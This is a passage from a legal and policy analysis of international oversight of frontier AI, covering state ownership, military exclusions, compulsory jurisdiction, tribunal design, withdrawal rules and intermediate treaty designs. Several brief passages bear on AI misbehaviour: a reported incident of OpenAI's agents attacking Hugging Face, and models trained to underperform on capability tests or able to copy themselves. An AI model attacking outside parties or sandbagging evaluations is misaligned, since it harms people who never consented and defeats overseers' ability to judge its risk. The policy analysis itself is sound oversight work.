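Kalash (2026) writes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has received public support. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins with small steps such as shareholdings, subsidies and export controls, and that by this definition it has already started.

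Different forms of state ownership and direction have very different legal effects. A 5% stake without special rights would change neither the attribution of a developer's conduct to the state nor the developer's immunity. Half the votes and several board seats would let the government direct the developer, but exactly half would not be enough for immunity in a country that, like the United States, requires a majority. The size of a stake can also be a poor guide to the government's influence. The US government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some decisions. It owns no stake in Nvidia, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after President Trump lobbied the board directly.

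Even a passive stake gives a government a financial reason to protect a developer. The value of the U.S. government's Intel shares fell from as much as $61 billion to about $41 billion within weeks in autumn 2026. A 5% stake in a developer worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, and a halt order could erase much of that. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government becomes a referee with a personal stake in the teams. An oversight body that relied on that government to report violations would face the same conflict of interest.

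Nationalisation does not look imminent. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, will struggle even to regulate it.

### Military exclusions

Euratom, the EU's AI Act and many international agreements leave out military activities. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, does not cover national defence. The effect of such an exclusion in a treaty on frontier AI would depend on how drafters defined it.

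An exclusion for anything a defence ministry operates would be the easiest to abuse. A government could put a private developer's next training run under the ministry and immediately remove it from oversight. Exempting military sites would have a similar problem, because a government can install chips on a base. The AI Act's exemption is narrower because it requires exclusively military or security use, but a state could claim that an unreleased model was purely military, and outsiders could not check the claim.

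It would be safer to cover all large training runs and exclude only what armed forces later do with a finished model. Inspectors could measure computing power and run safety tests without seeing target lists or battle plans. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows challenge inspections at military sites on similar terms. Governments would probably resist such inspections more for AI, because inspectors would often want to test the same capabilities that armed forces want to keep secret.

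### Whether state ownership helps an oversight body

State ownership would remove several of the refusals that make private developers hard to inspect. A government does not need a warrant to enter its own laboratory, and a minister can stop a training run without a court case. If a private developer breaks the rules, its government can offer the common excuse that it supervised the company properly, but a government that runs the laboratory would be responsible for the violation itself. A state-owned laboratory would also face less commercial pressure to release a model early, although military rivalry might replace it.

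This argument assumes that the government wants to comply. If it does not, the oversight body has lost the party it could most easily punish, the private developer. The European Commission can credibly threaten to fine a company, but a comparable penalty against the United States or China would cause a diplomatic crisis. A state agency can classify its work, which makes outside audits and complaints by employees much harder. A private developer can also make promises that its government refuses to make, as three American companies did in the Paris Declaration, but a state agency cannot.

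Ball raises practical objections to nationalisation in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Foreigners make up to half of the research staff at frontier developers, and a government project might not be able to employ them. Taxpayers might also refuse to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If he is right, nationalisation could slow a developer down. Some supporters of strict oversight would welcome that, but a rival in another country might take the lead.

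### A developer nationalised after its state joined

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty, and a private developer has signed a contract that lets the oversight body inspect it and order halts. Two years later, Congress nationalises the developer.

The treaty would still bind the United States, because a state cannot escape its obligations by reorganising itself. The effect on the contract depends on how Congress acts. If the government buys the shares, the company and its contract continue. If the government moves the staff, chips and models into a federal agency, the contract may bind only a company that no longer has them. Foreign shareholders might also claim compensation under an investment treaty, and under the CSOB test even a Gulf state's fund could qualify as an ordinary investor.

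Suppose the developer was in the middle of a banned training run when the government took over. Before the takeover, the United States was responsible only if it had failed to supervise the company. If the new agency continues the run, the United States itself commits the violation, and the oversight body no longer has to prove poor supervision.

If the president wants to comply, nationalisation makes it much easier. When the body asks for a halt, the president can tell the head of the agency to stop the run, and it can stop the same day. Before nationalisation, a federal agency would have had to issue an order, which the developer could have challenged in court.

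If the president wants the run to finish, the body is worse off than before. The agency can invoke any military exclusion, and the president can refuse inspectors on national security grounds, as American law already allows for chemical plants. Previously, the body could have taken the developer to arbitration and collected the award from the developer's assets abroad, but the agency may have no commercial assets there. Closing foreign markets to the agency would also do little harm if it trains models mainly for the government.

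To prepare for a state takeover, drafters could write a treaty that keeps a declared training run under inspection regardless of who takes control, bars states from reclassifying it as military, and waives state immunity for the oversight body's decisions. The contract could bind any successor, including a government agency. These clauses would preserve the legal duties, but if a government broke those duties, the body would still need that government's cooperation to get inspectors into the building.

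## The arguments for and against compulsory jurisdiction

If the host state cooperates, an oversight body can act against a private developer that refuses inspectors. Whether states should give it that power depends partly on what developers owe people in other countries and partly on how governments and companies would react.

### Harm to people who never agreed

A frontier model could seriously harm people in countries that have no authority over its developer. Those people have not accepted the risk, just as Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. They also cannot vote for the government that regulates the developer. If those who impose a serious risk on others should not be free to decide whether anyone may check it, oversight should not depend on the developer's agreement.

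This argument justifies regulation, but not necessarily by an international body. The host state can already compel its developers, and has reason to, because its own citizens face the same danger. But it receives most of the jobs and tax revenue, while much of the harm may fall elsewhere. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a risk fell evenly on everyone, about 96% of the likely victims would live in other countries.

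The same problem arose in a dispute over air pollution between Canada and the United States. In the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, began to damage crops and forests across the border in Washington state. The two countries agreed in 1935 to arbitrate. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious damage by fumes in another, and they set limits on the smelter's emissions. The arbitration required Canada's consent but not that of the private company that owned the smelter, which was not a party to the case.

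### Developers that can move

Developers can choose where to register and where to train their models, and some governments will compete for them by offering weaker rules. In seabed mining, The Metals Company has already looked for a more accommodating government. If only willing developers had to accept oversight, the riskiest projects would tend to go where nobody supervised them. Supporters of compulsion conclude that the same duties should apply wherever a developer goes.

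However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and strict rules may give developers a stronger reason to move to non-member states. Supporters can reply that a leading developer cannot easily move thousands of employees, and that its host state can forbid it to export its models. But computing power is easier to relocate. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Compulsory jurisdiction would therefore do little to prevent relocation unless member states also controlled who could buy chips.

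### Harm that money cannot repair

The law often lets companies take risks and makes them pay for any damage afterwards. This works badly when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage and would earn its developer $5 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion. But a developer with $200 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion and it gains by going ahead. Payment also cannot compensate people who have died. On this argument, the oversight body must be able to act before the harm occurs, without the consent of a developer that expects to profit.

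The weak point of this argument is the 1% estimate, because nobody can measure the real chance. If it were one in 100,000, the expected damage would be $20 million, and stopping the run would waste $5 billion and delay whatever benefits the model might bring. Supporters can answer that an inspection costs far less than a halt and may improve the estimate. The possibility of irreparable harm therefore supports compulsory testing more strongly than it supports a general power to stop training.

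### The developer with the most to hide

A developer knows more about its models than outsiders do. If it has found something alarming in them, it has more to lose from an inspection. The developers that volunteer for inspection will therefore tend to be those that need it least, and the rest will be inspected only if they are compelled.

Economists have a good answer to this, which is that a refusal is informative if everyone can see who refuses. Suppose five developers have risk levels from 1 to 5, and customers assume that any developer that refuses inspection has the average risk of all those that refuse. That average is 3 at first, so developers 1 and 2 improve their reputations by accepting. The average of the remaining three is then 4, so developer 3 accepts, and developer 4 soon accepts for the same reason. Only developer 5 still refuses, and customers can infer from its refusal that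 it is the most dangerous.

Outsiders cannot reliably interpret a refusal when developers also have innocent reasons to refuse, or when it is unclear who refused, as when British testers did not get Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer protecting a valuable method looks the same from outside as one hiding a bad test result. Nobody can draw conclusions from a refusal if they do not know that the project exists. Compulsion would be most useful against secret projects, although the oversight body would have to find them first.

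### Why states avoid binding dispute settlement

Opponents of compulsory jurisdiction usually argue first that it would discourage states from joining. A state joins a treaty only if it expects to gain, and a body with compulsory powers might stop the state's most valuable company for reasons its government rejects. The main host states therefore have the strongest reasons to stay out, and a strong treaty without them could achieve less than a weak one that included them.

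Governments have long left binding tribunals out of most treaties. Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, asks why, given that a tribunal would make the members' promises more credible. He answers that a tribunal also increases the members' combined losses when one of them violates the treaty. In Brewster's (2013) summary, a ruling harms the losing state's reputation without bringing the winner much benefit.

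Invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose two states together lose 4 from each violation. A tribunal would cut the chance of a violation from 40% to 20%, but each ruling would damage the losing state's reputation by a further 8. Without the tribunal, the two states together expect to lose 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. With it, they expect to lose 0.2 × (4 + 8) = 2.4, so they prefer not to have it, even though it would prevent half of the violations. If they lost 100 from each violation instead, they would expect to lose 40 without the tribunal and 0.2 × (100 + 8) = 21.6 with it, so they would want it.

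Guzman's argument therefore gives states a reason to accept binding rulings on AI if they think violations could be disastrous, but it applies less to penalties on developers. A fine moves money from the developer to the oversight body, which can spend it on inspections, whereas nobody gains when a state loses reputation. A mistaken halt order is closer to the loss Guzman describes, because it destroys value without making anyone safer.

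### Whether independent tribunals work less well

Posner and Yoo (2005) argue in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that independence makes international tribunals less effective. They call a tribunal dependent if the states in a dispute choose its members for that one case, and independent if it has permanent judges and compulsory jurisdiction. Dependent judges must find a result that both states can accept, or nobody will appoint them again. Independent judges may follow their own ideals or the interests of other states, and governments may then ignore them.

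Posner and Yoo scored each tribunal's independence out of five and compared the scores with how much states used the tribunal and how often they complied with its rulings.

| Tribunal | Independence score | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 30 | 40% |
| International Court of Justice, other cases | 2 | 62 | 72% |
| GATT trade panels | 0 | 298 | 38% |
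| World Trade Organization (WTO) | 5 | 313 | 66% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 32 | 4% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | Thousands | 80% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 12,800 | 82% |

The two courts with the highest compliance are independent, which seems to contradict the theory. Posner and Yoo exclude both because they think European states form a political community that the rest of the world lacks. They also doubt that the WTO improved on the GATT. When the complaining state won, the defendant fully complied in 73% of 41 WTO cases and 54% of 68 GATT cases from 1980 to 1994, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The lower rates in the table match their figures for disputes that ended in full concessions, including settlements.)

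Their best remaining evidence is the contrast within the International Court of Justice. But some of the "other cases" reached the Court through treaty clauses, which states accept in advance, so the comparison does not cleanly separate compulsion from consent.

Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that Posner and Yoo left out fifteen international courts, thirteen of which have compulsory jurisdiction and permanent judges with fixed terms. They add that states keep creating independent courts and using them. International tribunals had heard 18,277 cases by 2002, more than 80% of them in the last 13 years of that period. Helfer and Slaughter also cite a study by Colter Paulson of 14 cases brought to the International Court of Justice since 1987. States complied fully in nine and partly in five, and Paulson found no link between compliance and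 whether states had brought the case by special agreement.

Helfer and Slaughter argue that a state makes its promises more believable by accepting judges it does not control. They call this arrangement "constrained independence" because the tribunal's design, political pressure and professional norms still limit the judges.

Neither side's data can settle the question. Two states that jointly bring a border dispute to court probably both want it resolved, whereas a state that comes unwillingly is resisting from the start. Low compliance may therefore mean only that a tribunal gets harder cases. Posner and Yoo admit this problem and accept that it may leave them with the weaker claim that nobody has shown independent tribunals to work better. The growth in cases that Helfer and Slaughter describe does not necessarily show that courts are effective, and judging by the totals they give for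 individual courts, more than half of the cases came from the two European courts.

Later events give Posner and Yoo some support, since the WTO's appeal body, which has the highest independence score in the table, lost its quorum in 2019. Gulati, in *Judicial Independence at International Courts and Tribunals*, draws the opposite lesson and would rather let a court disappear for a while than keep one without basic independence. Cogan (2008), in *Competition and Control in International Adjudication*, takes a middle position. He agrees that judges need independence but thinks states have few effective ways to correct them, so states may avoid or ignore their courts. He would therefore let international courts compete. That would be risky for AI, since a developer that could choose between two bodies might pick the more lenient one.

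All these figures concern states. Posner and Yoo's explanation of why domestic courts succeed may be more relevant to developers. They argue that domestic judges can be independent and still effective partly because police and other officials enforce their judgments. If host states enforced an oversight body's orders against their own developers, the body's independence would be much less of a handicap. Posner and Yoo's warning would apply mainly when a host state sided with its developer.

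### When one refusal blocks everyone

Guzman explains why states avoid binding tribunals, but he also thinks international lawyers value consent too highly. In *The Case Against Consent in International Law* (2012), he points out that if any affected state can refuse a new rule, states can adopt only rules that benefit all of them. Suppose a limit on AI training would benefit nine states by 10 units each but harm a tenth by 15. The ten states together would gain 75, yet the tenth would refuse. The other nine could compensate it for agreeing. Guzman accepts that such concessions help, but he does not think they help enough.

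Guzman's fairly modest remedy is for states to give more weight to non-binding standards from international organisations and tribunals, and to expect each other to follow them. Such a standard could put pressure on a host state that never accepted it, but it would not give inspectors access to a data centre. *The Consent Problem in International Law* (2011), an earlier version of the article, describes the European Union as a conspicuous exception, because its institutions can take some decisions over a member's objections.

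Guzman writes about the consent of states. His argument is stronger for developers, because the principle of consent does not protect companies.

Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, found that international law on competition, climate change and the financing of terrorism still depended largely on consent, but that informal and unilateral action was increasingly replacing that law. Such action depends less on consent and is often more hierarchical. AI oversight may be changing in the same way. The EU questions American developers under its own law, and a single letter from the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. Developers that helped defeat a compulsory treaty could still face compulsion from the most powerful governments, and smaller states would have no say in it.

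### A powerful body in the wrong hands

Critics fear that compulsory powers would concentrate control over AI instead of limiting it. A body that could stop any developer could also choose which ones continued. If one government or company gained control of the body, it could halt its rivals and let its own project proceed, and no higher authority could quickly correct this. Governments have misused international inspections before. In January 1999, American officials said that US spies had worked undercover in the United Nations teams searching for banned weapons in Iraq.

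Supporters of compulsion can reply that a few executives and two governments already have great power over frontier AI, with few outside checks. They can add that a body that can stop a training run but cannot train models would be less dangerous than a developer that can do both. This reply is convincing only if the body cannot favour one developer. Its halt orders could cover every training run with the same features, and could expire after 30 days unless a court renewed them. It should also hold no copies of models. MIRI's draft treaty lets its agency demand copies, which would make the agency far more valuable to anyone who took it over.

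### Leaks of weights and methods

Compulsory inspection could spread the capabilities it is meant to contain. Inspectors might need access to a model's weights (its parameters) and to the developer's code and methods. Each additional person with access makes theft more likely, and some inspectors would come from rival countries. A thief could misuse stolen weights much as anyone can misuse an open-weight model.

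Model weights are easier to protect from inspectors than training methods are. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. But if inspectors had to work on the developer's premises without their own devices, and the only outside connection carried 10 kilobytes a second, sending out the whole model would take more than three years. A valuable training method might fit into a few sentences that an inspector could remember.

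The body could reduce the risk of inspectors leaking developers' secrets by testing how a model behaves without asking how it was built. Developers also lose methods when their employees join competitors, so inspectors would add to an existing problem. Trager and colleagues propose certifying states, which would keep foreign inspectors away from the secrets altogether but would rely on national regulators.

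### A hearing and an appeal

A halt order from an international body can make a developer lose its lead over its competitors, and the tests behind the order may be wrong. A developer that never agreed to the body's authority has not given up any right to defend itself, so it should be able to see the evidence, answer it and appeal to independent judges. Many international bodies give companies no such procedure, so critics argue that states should not trust these bodies with compulsory powers.

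Requiring a full hearing before every order would let a dangerous training run continue in the meantime. The Kadi judgments allowed authorities to freeze assets first and give reasons soon afterwards. An oversight body could similarly stop a run at once, explain its decision within two days and have two weeks to persuade a judge. If it failed, the developer could resume the run and perhaps claim compensation. Review by such a court would make compulsory jurisdiction compatible with the demand for a hearing. The body would still need permission to show the judge any secret intelligence it had relied on.

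### Rules that go out of date

AI changes faster than governments usually negotiate, and a compulsory rule binds developers until somebody changes it. A few years after it is set, a limit on computing power might block safe projects or miss dangerous ones that need less computing. An outdated voluntary standard does less damage because developers can abandon it.

Finke examines how a treaty that limited the computing power used for training could later relax that limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of risk. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to measure. Developers would try to satisfy any condition the treaty set, whether or not doing so served its purpose, and others might try to keep the limit after it stopped being useful. Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out suitable conditions. If the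 members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A deadline prevents old rules from lasting indefinitely, but a state that opposes all limits could wait for it and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of only some members could allow the move to the next phase. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, for example, two thirds of the members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds the others too. A similar rule would keep an AI treaty current, though it would make host states more nervous about joining.

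### When the host state leaves

Compulsory jurisdiction over a developer normally lasts only while its host state stays in the treaty. The developer cannot withdraw itself, but it can lobby its government to withdraw.

Finke sets out the general rules on leaving a treaty, which come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the members agree. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 rules it out unless the members intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after an unforeseen change in circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were essential to the members' consent and the change radically transforms their remaining duties. Finke thinks this would most likely happen if a non-member gained a realistic chance of developing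 more advanced AI than the members.

Many arms control treaties let a state leave over "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke would include a similar clause in an AI treaty, with four months' notice, only if a state outside the treaty might be able to develop frontier AI.

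The four-month notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre, so that members would have time to stay ahead of it. This may be too short to control developers in a state that leaves, because they already have data centres and could prepare a training run during the notice period, then start it the day after the period ends. A longer period would bind them for longer, but Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom.

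Drafters could make some of a developer's duties continue after its state leaves the treaty. The host state's implementing law would usually remain in force until the legislature repealed it. The treaty could also require that any training run begun before the withdrawal stay under inspection until the run ended. Under a similar but much longer rule in the Energy Charter Treaty, existing investments stay protected for twenty years after a state withdraws.

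The International Criminal Court also keeps its authority over crimes committed while a state was a member. The Philippines left in 2019, but in March 2025 it arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague over killings that allegedly took place before it left. The arrest was possible because a new president had fallen out with the Duterte family. A government that left an AI treaty to free its developer from oversight would not want to help the inspectors.

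### Three intermediate designs

States could also choose something between full compulsion and none. They could make reporting compulsory but leave inspection to agreement. They could apply the strongest powers only to models above a certain level of capability, or let developers opt out but lose access to chips or customers. The table shows how far each design addresses the objections to compulsion.

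| Objection | Compulsory reporting, consensual inspection | Powers above a capability threshold | Opt-out that costs chips or markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States will not join** | Mostly met, because no inspector can enter against a developer's will | Partly met, because the strongest powers may seem distant | Partly met, but a host state would still see its companies excluded |
| **Someone may capture the body** | Mostly met, because the body can only collect information | Partly met, because it can stop only a few projects | Not met, because whoever controls access has great power |
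| **Inspectors may leak secrets** | Mostly met, because the developer decides what they see | Not met for the most valuable models | Partly met, because a developer can refuse at a price |
| **Developers are owed a hearing** | Mostly met, because there are few orders to appeal | Met only if there is a court | Met only if developers can appeal against exclusion |
| **Rules may go out of date** | Partly met, because an outdated report does little harm | Mostly met, if the tests keep up | Not met, because developers pay for refusing outdated rules too |

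Under compulsory reporting, developers would have to declare large training runs, test results and serious incidents, and their host states would punish false declarations. Everyone would know which projects existed and who had refused inspection, so refusals would become more informative. Cloud companies and chip sellers could file their own reports, which the oversight body could compare with the developers'. But a developer could report a dangerous result and keep training, so this design does not prevent harm that compensation cannot repair.

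A capability threshold would deal with that problem more directly. The body would have only reporting powers until a model could, for example, copy itself to other computers without help. The body could then inspect the project and stop it. Finke notes that limits based on capability could track the danger better than limits on computing power. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that a determined developer could not get around. A developer might avoid the threshold by not testing its model, or by training the model to do badly on the tests.

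The treaty could therefore presume that any model above a certain size has crossed the threshold until its developer proves otherwise, and could require tests at intervals during training. The powers should also take effect automatically, without governments first having to vote that an emergency exists. In the coal crisis of 1959, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community could not use its emergency powers because too few governments voted to declare a crisis.

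The opt-out is the only one of these designs that could reach a developer in a state outside the treaty, because members can deny the developer chips and customers without that state's help. The penalty for refusing must exceed what the developer expects to gain, and the penalty calculation for different numbers of developers suggests that members may be unable to impose one large enough to deter some of them. The threat to withhold chips would also be weak against American developers.

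These designs could be combined. Reporting could begin for every developer in the member states as soon as the treaty took effect, while inspection and halt orders could wait until the capability threshold was reached. Developers outside the treaty could lose access to chips or markets if they refused to accept the same duties. States not ready to accept halt orders could join for reporting alone and add the stronger powers later through a separate protocol, much as states can with the International Atomic Energy Agency's additional protocol.
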